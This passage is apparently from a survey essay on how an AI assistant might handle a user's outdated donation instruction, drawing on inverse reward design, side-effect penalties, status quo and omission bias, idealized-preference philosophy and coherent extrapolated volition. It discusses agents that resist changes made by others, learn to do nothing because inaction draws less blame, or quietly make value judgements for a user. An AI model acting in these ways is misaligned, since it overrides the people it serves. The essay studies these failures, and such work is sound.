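In simulations on small grid maps, robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the formula literally. The method worked less well when software first sorted each patch of ground into one of the types Alice knew about, because the robot then had more trouble working out what to be unsure about. The literal robots also did worse after this sorting, because some lava was mistaken for the target. An assistant could make the same mistake as these literal robots if it classified the shelter's closure as "monthly donation" and carried on.

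The woman's instruction resembles Alice's formula. She wrote it assuming the shelter would be open, so we can infer almost nothing from her silence about other shelters. We could infer more if she had considered the closure and still named only one shelter.

This kind of caution also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including good things such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method in that direction. Researchers are still studying the underlying problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, and an agent that optimizes an approximation of them.

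### Doing nothing is also a choice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning needs a reference point, and that different reference points lead to different plans. The shelter table shows how much this can matter. Subtract the national charity's scores from every row, so that each option is measured by how much better or worse it is than the national charity:

| Option | Animals near home | As many as possible | No shelter that kills healthy animals | Worst |
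|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shelter | 100 | −80 | −130 | −130 |
| A national charity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping the money | 30 | −70 | −50 | −70 |

The worst-case rule now picks the national charity, although nothing about the woman has changed. If the scores are relative to the other shelter, the rule picks that shelter. The order of the averages stays the same. So in this example, the worst-case rule favours whichever option the designer treats as normal.

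One natural reference point for a robot is its starting position, which makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Another is its usual behaviour on familiar ground, which makes it carry on as much like before as it can. The second worked better in preliminary tests, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones. For the woman's assistant, the first would mean keeping the money and the second would mean continuing to give $200 a month to an animal charity, and an engineer could defend either as the cautious option.

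Work on side effects in the late 2010s ran into the same difficulty. Instead of modelling what a person values, an engineer can penalize the agent for changing things:

score = value of the task − λ × amount of change from a baseline

If sending the money to the other shelter counts as one unit of change and keeping it counts as none, the assistant keeps the money whenever λ is above 31. But change could be measured against the world as it was when the woman gave her instruction, or against the world as it would be if the assistant did nothing. The first baseline gives an agent a reason to resist changes that other people make. The second penalizes the assistant for holding back if the $200 is a standing order at her bank, because the money goes to the closed shelter's account unless the assistant acts to stop it.

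Keeping the money has consequences too. The animals go without it this month, and if the woman is away for a year, they go without $2,400. The score of 30 for keeping the money assumes a short delay, so an assistant that never revised the score would treat a year's wait as no worse than a week's.

### What people have left alone

Another idea from the same period is that the present state of the world already reflects what people want. For example, a robot might enter a living room with a vase in the middle of the floor. People have walked through the room for years, and if they didn't care about the vase, someone would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can infer that it should go around the vase too, even if no one has told it to.

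The woman's assistant could reason the same way about $3,000 that she hasn't touched in five years. The inference is strongest when keeping something took effort, as when people step around a vase in a busy room. Unopened post is weaker evidence because it piles up when nobody deals with it. The woman may have made an effort to keep her savings, or she may just not have dealt with them.

People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which makes it harder to infer their values from their circumstances. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the first group, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's service, despite its lower rates. In the second group,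 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. An assistant that inferred each group's values from the service it had would conclude that the two groups wanted opposite things. Some customers may have moved to areas that suited them, but that can't explain a similar result from an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About 90% declined to swap, even though random assignment should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less.

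### For and against favouring the status quo

Bostrom and Ord define "status quo bias" as a mistaken preference for something because it is the status quo, and they propose a reversal test to detect it. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, the next step is to consider decreasing it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side, since this can be true of only a few levels. Bostrom and Ord aimed the test at opposition to raising human intelligence.

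The test can be applied to the size of the woman's donation. Her assistant won't raise it to $220 or cut it to $180, yet $200 is unlikely to be exactly the best amount. The assistant has a good reason to leave the figure alone, since she chose it and it is hers to change. Bostrom and Ord set such considerations aside and ask only whether the consequences would be good. The test is harder to meet for a company whose assistants keep every user's existing insurer, subscriptions and charities by default. The company would have to explain why the existing arrangement is so often the best one, or why switching isn't worth the trouble.

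Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition can justify keeping things as they are. For example, they may justify the United States not adopting the metric system. Risk can also justify avoiding a change, but only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because unexpected results can be good.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test to deal with transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe treatment would exactly offset it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison clears, so everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent that. They conclude that the higher level was better all along, and that those who opposed it were attached to the status quo.

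The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain that this bias covers two kinds of value. Some things are valuable as the particular things they are. Cohen thinks Michelangelo should not have destroyed his *David*, even if he could have made a finer statue from the same material. Other things matter because of someone's relation to them, as a wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it. Cohen allows that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, although we should still regret what we lose.

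Critics have offered other explanations for these cases. Pugh and colleagues suspect that a shared history explains much of our reaction, since replacing a statue finished yesterday with a better one seems far less objectionable. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who cares only about outcomes can explain many of the cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points to the pain of losing things we have become attached to. Quigley's account may be the most useful for an assistant, because the assistant can ask people what they are attached to.

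Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. If a change in either direction would damage something valuable that exists now, a person has a reason to oppose both, though other reasons may be stronger. Nebel also doubts that better information would always remove status quo bias, since experiments have found it in people who seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Nebel gives the example of New Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it beat the old formula in blind tests. Americans rejected it because they objected to losing the original, not because they disliked the taste, and the company had predicted only their taste preferences.

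Cohen's conservatism therefore differs from the worst-case rule. An assistant that knew the woman's values perfectly would not need that rule, but it could still have reason to preserve things she values. Cohen's argument gives it no reason to keep her $200, because any other $200 would be just as good and the shelter no longer exists. The argument might support helping the dogs that used to live there over an equal number of other dogs. It matters more for an assistant that tidies up. If the assistant replaced her childhood drawings with cleaned-up copies and deleted the originals, it might improve every measurable quality of the pictures but destroy what she cared about.

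### People who have no settled answer

The shelter table assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true. But the woman may be undecided, in which case she has no settled view for the assistant to discover.

Language models seem poor at representing indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* asked people and models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney or to flip a coin. People often chose the coin, and the models rarely did. Rewording this option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the least decisive model but still chose the coin much less often than people did. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

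The researchers then trained four smaller models further on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. The models learned to flip coins, but mostly at the wrong times. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. An assistant with the same fault would hold back when the woman had a clear view and go ahead when she was torn.

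Undecided people may also give definite answers that they later reverse. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, which repeated six questions over two weeks, only 5 of 52 people answered all six the same way every time. On the three controversial questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause.

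Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to separate sessions, which give another measure of this instability. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling itself, since models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%. Even so, people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled one another. The samples were small, and 30 of the 82 people recruited answered too few questions to be included.

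Someone who gives different answers on different days may be torn, or may not mind. If the woman doesn't mind which charity gets the money, her assistant achieves nothing by holding back, and the animals lose a month's support. If she is torn, an irreversible gift based on one day's answer is risky. The assistant could find out by asking whether she would be happy for it to choose.

Delaying a decision doesn't always help someone who is torn. If a doctor can't decide which of two patients should get a donated kidney, the kidney won't stay usable while the doctor thinks it over. Giving it to either patient, even by coin flip, is better than letting it go to waste.

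### Blame for acting and the wish for caution

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm more leniently when it results from a failure to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

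This omission bias mainly concerns blame, so it is weak evidence that people want cautious assistants. The woman might be angrier if her assistant funded a shelter she abhors than if it gave the animals nothing, and still want it to risk donating. In the combined studies, the effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on active and passive generosity, found no such effect in what people chose. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people dividing money chose a selfish default more often when someone could punish them. An assistant that learned from users' complaints might similarly learn to do nothing because inaction attracts less blame.

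Medicine provides somewhat better evidence that people prefer inaction. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, omission bias also affects people's judgments about their own care. Some people refuse a vaccine that carries minimal risk and prevents a common, dangerous illness. But they are accepting a greater danger to avoid a smaller one, and it isn't clear that they would want an assistant to do the same.

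There is very little direct evidence that people want an AI to hold back. The students who objected to the unapproved email wanted to see it before it went out, which is different from wanting it to stay unsent. In the experiment with AI advisors, participants often refused to let any advisor act for them, but they could still make the decision themselves. A better test would be to tell people that their assistant can't reach them and that waiting has a downside, then ask whether it should make its best guess or leave things as they are. If researchers varied the size of that downside and the chance of a bad guess, they could also estimate how much weight people give to the worst case.

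## Idealized preferences in moral philosophy

The last of the assistant's four responses is idealization. The assistant would send the woman's $200 to the veterinary clinic in her town, because she would choose the clinic if she knew that it was about to close and that the next town's shelter had plenty of money. Many moral philosophers hold that what a person would want under better conditions determines what is good for that person.

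### Asking an improved self for advice

The most influential version of this idea is the full-information account. For the woman, it works as follows:

1. Start with her as she is, including her desires, habits and character.
2. Give her every relevant fact about her options, along with a vivid sense of what each would be like, and correct any mistakes in her reasoning.
3. Show this improved self the actual woman's situation, including what the actual woman doesn't know and where she is likely to slip up.
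4. Ask what the improved self would want the actual woman to want. The answer is what is good for her.

The last step is to ask the fully informed self for advice, because the two selves have different needs. In an essay on these theories, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to a film. That person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and doesn't want to look it up.

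The idealized-preference account goes further than the common-sense view that informed people choose better. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) explains that, on this account, informed desires make things good for a person and don't merely indicate what is good. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not desire it, but if they would love it once they tried it, then it is good for them because they would love it.

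The idea is at least as old as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of what people would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the result. Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", from 1952, was meant instead to explain what makes an act morally right. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. An act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Because the observer has no attachments, it can't represent the woman's own point of view. It would treat her fondness for dogs as just one more fact about the world.

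Richard Brandt (1979) replaced the observer with the person whose good is in question. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, people repeatedly and vividly bring the relevant facts to mind when those facts matter. Brandt counted the desires that survive this process as rational. If the woman pictured the other shelter's bank balance each time a payment fell due, her desire to give to it might fade. Brandt included only facts available to the science of the day, and Don Loeb later objected that a person's good would then depend on the state of science.

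Peter Railton (1986) added the idea of an advisor, an idealized version of the person who wants things on the actual person's behalf. Railton defined a person's good as what "he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. Railton also required that a person's good not be "intolerably alienating", meaning that it must be able to engage that person.

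David Lewis (1989) relied less on information and more on imagination, holding that something is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. This definition depends on second-order preferences, so even a strong craving doesn't count if the person would rather not have it.

Michael Smith (1994) extended the approach from a person's good to reasons for action in general. He used the example of a squash player who is furious after losing. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player might hit the winner with the racket, so the rational self would advise leaving the court. Smith also expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If they did, it would matter much less whose improved self an assistant consulted.

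### Faults in actual preferences

People's preferences can go wrong in several ways. Someone may reach for a glass of bleach believing it is water. Someone else may decide in haste and later regret it, and an addict may crave a drug while wishing not to. People who have gone without something for years may stop wanting it, as when a woman who never had the chance to go to school says she has no use for education. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that satisfying such adapted preferences is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

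These faults need different remedies. Telling the thirsty person about the bleach is enough, but the hasty person needs time. The addict may already know every fact about the drug and need something else, such as Brandt's repeated exposure or a rule that gives priority to the wish not to crave it. Adaptation is the hardest to undo. If the woman without schooling learns exactly what a school offers, her reaction may still result from having gone without it. We could ask what she would want if she had grown up differently, but that would mean asking someone with a different life.

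The case for idealizing is therefore strongest when a person is missing a fact. Few philosophers would object to an assistant that kept the bleach away from a thirsty person, and most would accept the gift to the clinic. Disagreement grows as the improvements go beyond correcting beliefs.

### Lives that one mind cannot compare

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that full information accounts are unworkable. To advise someone on how to live, an improved self would have to know what each possible life is like. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to know what another is like. For example, someone who remembers a hundred first kisses can't experience a first kiss the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

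The improved self might avoid this problem by living each life in turn, losing its memory after each one, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the improved self could still misjudge it. He also objects that the process might drive the improved self mad.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change the chooser's tastes, so the same person can judge both. But someone who chooses between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference.

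Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. The account could also require the advisor to know less, such as only what the person is capable of knowing. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern suggests that Sobel's argument fails without the requirement that the improved self never make a mistake. Gwern also summarizes two theses that reply to Sobel. In one, Stephen Campbell accepts a ranking of lives that is accurate but imprecise, like our everyday rankings. In the other, Anton Tupa denies that an advisor must adopt the outlook of the person living a life to assess it.

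Allowing that the improved self can be mistaken is a problem for anyone who uses the account to define a person's good. If the improved self's verdict is what makes something good, there is no separate fact for it to get wrong. The problem is smaller if the verdict is only a guess about what is good. crazy88 and the co-author draw this distinction in defence of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI that would act on people's improved preferences. Such an AI needs an answer that is good enough, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. The woman's choice between charities is also much easier than a choice between whole lives.

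Sobel's "too many voices" objection applies even to small choices. People's outlooks change as they age, so each person has many improved selves. Suppose that three fully informed versions of the woman rank her options as follows:

| Improved self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 | Veterinary clinic | National charity | Food bank |
| At 50 | National charity | Food bank | Veterinary clinic |
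| At 70 | Food bank | Veterinary clinic | National charity |

Two of her three improved selves prefer the clinic to the national charity, two prefer the national charity to the food bank, and two prefer the food bank to the clinic, so whichever option the assistant picks, a majority would prefer another. The assistant could follow the self closest to her present age, but that seems arbitrary if the others know just as much. crazy88 and their co-author suggest letting the selves trade votes, so that each gives way on what matters less to it. That would usually produce an answer, but the answer might depend on the trading rules.

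### Which presentation of the facts counts

Brandt wanted people to have the relevant facts before them in an "ideally vivid way". In 1988 David Velleman objected that people may form different desires depending on how the same facts are presented. There may be no single ideally vivid way to present them.

The woman swayed by photographs of sad dogs illustrates the problem. An assistant could accurately inform her about the clinic with either a picture of one limping spaniel or a table of the 50 animals it treated last month. The picture would give her a better idea of what an injured dog goes through, while the table would better show her how many animals the clinic treats. She could study both, but then her choice might depend on which she saw last.

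By the standard of Sidgwick's perfect forecast, the better presentation is the one that gives a more accurate sense of what the option would be like. This works for pineapple, because a taste conveys exactly what the person is deciding about. It works less well for a gift to charity, because the woman will never experience what her money does for the animals, and so no presentation can serve as a sample of it.

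### Why improve a desire at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch questions the motive for idealizing desires at all. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and nobody would have that reason to check the battery. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if those desires are a way of detecting what is good for them. But the full-information account holds that desires make things good. Enoch asks why a philosopher who believes this should prefer improved desires to the ones people have.

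One argument for idealizing desires is that it gives more plausible results, since almost nobody thinks it is good for a thirsty person to drink bleach. Enoch considers this ad hoc because the philosopher adjusts people's actual desires until the answers look right. That suggests the philosopher already has some other idea of what is good for people. Another argument is that we treat considered desires as more authoritative in everyday life. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, rightly or wrongly, that values exist independently of us and that careful thought helps us detect them. He concedes that this argument is stronger for philosophers who admit to revising our everyday idea of value, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealization do admit this.

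Sobel also offers a reason for idealizing that needs no independent standard. A woman might long to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In a sense she doesn't want this marriage, because she wants the happy one she imagines. A desire based on accurate information is more truly a desire for its object. Someone who believes that desires make things good can therefore consistently prefer informed desires.

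A taste test shows how this could work. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a researcher might have them cleanse their palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. These steps improve the test without requiring the researcher to have a view about which flavour should win. Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self as the judge, because it is hard to know what such a self would want. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

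Sobel's defence seems sound for missing facts, but it doesn't justify every change that philosophers have built into the improved self. It supports sending the woman's money to the clinic, because she is wrong about the other shelter's finances. It doesn't support calming her down, making her more consistent or curing her weakness for sad dogs, unless those changes would also give her a more accurate idea of her options. Sobel accepts this limit, and says that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't forecast accurately.

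### An advisor with different tastes

An improved self might also want things that don't appeal to the actual person. In Rosati's argument, as Norlin describes it, an improved self advising a blunt person must be able to empathize with that person's friends to understand how the bluntness hurts them. If the actual person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not matter to them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

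Sobel thinks this worry is exaggerated, since people routinely follow the preferences of those who know more. Visitors ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good and don't find the answers alien. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. But in these cases the person soon finds out whether the advice was good, whereas the blunt person without empathy might follow the advisor's recommendation for years and never see the point of it.

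*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues from Railton's own definition that an improved self can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for that person to have. The person must therefore have some way to acquire the desire rationally, which limits what the improved self can want to what it could reliably convey. The gift to the clinic easily meets this condition because the reason for it fits in a text message, but a recommendation that the woman could never understand would not.

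The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny machines in patterns it can't explain to him. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the giant self tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that created the giant self, but he can't tell whether that process leads to insight or to something like brainwashing.

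Sobel also suggested that an improved self might look down on the actual one. It might see ordinary human life as most of us would see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, because an ideal judge need not share human reactions such as contempt. But the more human reactions a philosopher removes from the judge, the less reason the actual person has to see it as an improved version of themselves.

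Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* proposes a remedy that keeps the advisor closer to the person. Rosati had argued that the account can't help people decide what kind of person to be, because it identifies them with their current motives. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their motives. The blunt person may wish to be kinder, which would give them their own reason to listen to an empathetic advisor. This doesn't help with a blunt person who has no such wish. Norlin treats whether ordinary people would care about their advisor's wishes as an empirical question.

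### The economists' version

Economists encountered the same problem. They had long assumed that people have stable preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off, but psychologists found that trivial features of a situation can change what people choose. In a well-known example, diners take more cake when the cafeteria puts it at the front of the counter and more fruit when the fruit is there. If a diner's choice depends on the layout, it doesn't show whether cake or fruit would be better for that diner.

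Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They see no psychological grounds for believing that this agent exists. A diner with perfect information and flawless logic might still find cake more tempting when it is displayed at eye level. If so, removing the diner's errors would not uncover a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

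Their critique has impressed some philosophers, including Thoma (2020), who calls it powerful. Daniel Hausman questioned it, and in *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. As Hausman reads them, they think policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than aim to satisfy purified preferences. An assistant that adopted this view would give the woman good information about charities and leave the decision to her.

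*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On this view, an economist can ask which preferences would be coherent for a person without claiming that an inner agent already has them.

This removes the psychological objection, but coherence alone often can't determine what the purified preferences should be. The person described earlier breaks expected utility theory by preferring a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The economist can make the person coherent by changing the first choice, so that they take the risk both times, or by changing the second, so that they play safe both times. An assistant would invest this person's savings quite differently in the two cases. To choose between these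 corrections, the economist needs a reason other than coherence to think that one of the original choices was the mistake.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the differences between economists' methods to two principles. One is that the preferences used to judge people's welfare should not vary with context. The other is consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to people's own choices. These principles conflict when a cafeteria's layout affects whether a diner chooses cake or fruit, because deferring to the diner's choice in every layout means accepting preferences that vary with context.

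### Two improved versions of the donor

Suppose an assistant has time to idealize the woman properly and can simulate her well enough to find out how she would react. It tries two procedures that use the same facts.

The first is immersion. Before deciding, the simulated woman spends a week at each organization she might support. She meets the people who run it, handles the animals and talks to the pet owners. She also visits a farm where a national charity is campaigning to get hens out of cages.

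The second is detachment. She receives the facts as figures, without names, places or pictures, and has to give the same weight to the same amount of suffering wherever it occurs. She learns that $200 a month would pay to treat four pets at the clinic or to get 400 hens out of cages. (These numbers are invented.) She then takes as long as she likes to decide.

| Option | Rank after immersion | Rank after detachment |
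|---|---|---|
| Veterinary clinic | 1 | 2 |
| National charity | 2 | 1 |
| Shelter in the next town | 3 | 3 |

After immersion, she can't forget an old man who was about to give up his dog because he couldn't pay for an operation. She thinks the figures left out what matters most, that these are her neighbours' animals. After detachment, she thinks the old man's dog won because she happened to meet it. Neither version of her has a false belief or made a mistake in logic, so more information won't settle the disagreement.

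Carlsmith argues that this problem is general. People have a disorganized mix of desires, habits and principles that a procedure has to make coherent, not a complete set of values that it could simply read out. Different procedures can produce different results, and even the order in which someone reads the same books may matter. To call one result correct, we need a reason to prefer the procedure that produced it, and Carlsmith considers three possible sources for that reason.

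Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, but both versions of the woman have it, so we can't use it to choose between them. Adding empathy, calm or consistency requires a value judgement, and the facts can't show that a calm hour is better than an emotional one.

We might instead use the woman's own views about how to decide. She wishes that photographs of sad dogs didn't sway her, which favours detachment. But she might reject detachment if she knew it would end her support for animals in her own town. Franklin and colleagues observe that people often resolve such conflicts differently depending on their circumstances and how the issue is presented. Carlsmith also asks why a preference about procedures should outrank her other preferences. She could equally judge a procedure by how it would affect her love of local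 animals.

We might instead ask which procedure she would choose after idealization. But the immersed woman and the detached woman would each choose the method she had gone through, so both methods would pass this test. Brainwashing could pass it too if it left the victim grateful. Adding further checks doesn't help, because someone would have to choose those too. Even if ten copies of the woman spent a thousand years reviewing each step, someone would still have to justify using ten copies rather than a hundred.

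Carlsmith concludes that choosing a procedure is itself an act of valuing. If the woman decides to trust what she would think after a week at the clinic, she is partly creating her values rather than discovering what they were all along. She can treat her improved selves as advisors and decide how much to listen to each. This changes the role of idealization more than it reduces its usefulness, since she can still learn a good deal from knowing that she would choose the clinic after one kind of reflection and the hens after another.

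The disagreement would be less troubling if most reasonable procedures led to the same answer once people carried them far enough, and perhaps they would, as Smith expected of fully rational people. One might argue that the woman should assume such agreement. If her improved selves would agree, she loses by ignoring them. If they wouldn't, no answer is more correct than another, so she loses nothing by following one, provided she has no firm convictions now. But if she cares deeply about her town's animals, and a procedure that is no better than its rivals leads her to stop caring, she has lost something that matters to her.

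Partial agreement is easier to find, and Carlsmith grants that it can be enough to show that some choices are mistakes. Both versions of the woman rank the shelter in the next town last because it doesn't need the money. The assistant first predicted that she would choose that shelter, and this prediction now looks wrong under either procedure.

The assistant still has to choose between the clinic and the hens. If it picks one procedure and sends the money, it has made a value judgement on her behalf, and she may never learn that a judgement was needed. If it can reach her, it can tell her that the shelter has plenty of money, that the clinic is about to close, and that the national charity could help far more animals. She can then decide for herself whether to visit the clinic, compare the figures, or choose without doing either.

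## Proposals for AI that acts on idealized or inferred values

An engineer who wants an AI to act on idealized preferences has to decide which improved version of a person it should consult. In the most ambitious proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that would act for all of humanity. Many of the same problems arise when much less is at stake, such as $200 a month.

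### What the AI would extrapolate

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The gift to the veterinary clinic is similar because the woman would choose the clinic if she knew about its finances and the other shelter's.

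The superintelligence would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth condition because people's values develop through contact with others, so the AI should not model each person as if they had made every decision alone.

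Yudkowsky uses three measures of how uncertain or remote an extrapolation is:

- Spread is high when the AI can't predict what the person would want. It might find a 60% chance that the woman would choose the clinic and a 40% chance that she would choose the hens.
- Muddle is high when the person's wishes contradict one another. Someone might not want a banana after getting one, but complain if they didn't get one.
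- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

The clinic is at a short distance for the woman, the hens may be at a medium distance, and the galaxy-sized brain Carlsmith imagined is at a long distance.

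Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should extrapolate only a short distance from the friend's actual wishes, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in one another's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks the helper should accept that decision. He adds that AI calls for different precautions, but the concern about bad extrapolation also applies to today's assistants, whose predictions often barely improve on a baseline.

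### What happens when wishes conflict

The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. Extrapolated wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, their wishes show little spread or muddle, and nobody else strongly disagrees. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not the same as majority rule.

The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

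The proposal combines idealization with deference and conservatism. If the AI couldn't yet predict humanity's choice, it would leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, gives the example of people who would all object to an AI turning them into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. It could treat one person's inconsistent preferences similarly. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions can still choose their own topping, while the AI makes sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

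Inaction is harder to defend when it lets harm continue. If people's extrapolated wishes conflicted over factory farming, for example, an AI that stayed out of the dispute would let the farming go on. Arbital argues that a small group's strong objection should be enough to protect animals, because few people would gain much from harming them in a world with superintelligence. This is a prediction about what idealized people would care about, and it may be right.

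An AI could instead let people's extrapolated volitions bargain, much as the woman's improved selves might trade votes. The outcome would then depend on what happens if the talks fail. In one version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, the average result of a random draw is:

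0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty world would be worth 0, so the majority would do better to give up everything than to risk the draw. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out a random dictator as the fallback.

Yudkowsky revised the proposal as he wrote it. By the end of the section on coherence, he worried that its rules would require too much agreement before anyone could improve on the programmers' first design, so he made them optional for the first version.

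### Specifying a process instead of values

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that instead of listing the right values, designers could specify a process for finding them and leave the AI to work out the result. The woman would be doing something similar if, rather than naming another charity, she told her assistant, "If the shelter closes, send the money wherever my sister thinks best."

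The main argument for indirect normativity is that any list of values would preserve its writers' mistakes. Arbital's example is that the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. People could also find it easier to agree on a process for choosing values than on the values themselves. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it, and people who disagree about whether animals matter might agree on a procedure for deciding. According to Arbital, though, agreeing on a procedure is easier before anyone knows the answer. A scientist expects to accept an unwelcome measurement, but someone who cares deeply about animals may not accept a verdict that animals don't matter.

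Bostrom also considered an AI that aims to do whatever is morally right, and one that follows humanity's extrapolated volition only where morality permits. Each proposal leaves choices to the designers. For coherent extrapolated volition, they must decide whose wishes to include, for example whether to include those of people with severe dementia. If they include only living humans, animals will count only as much as idealized humans care about them.

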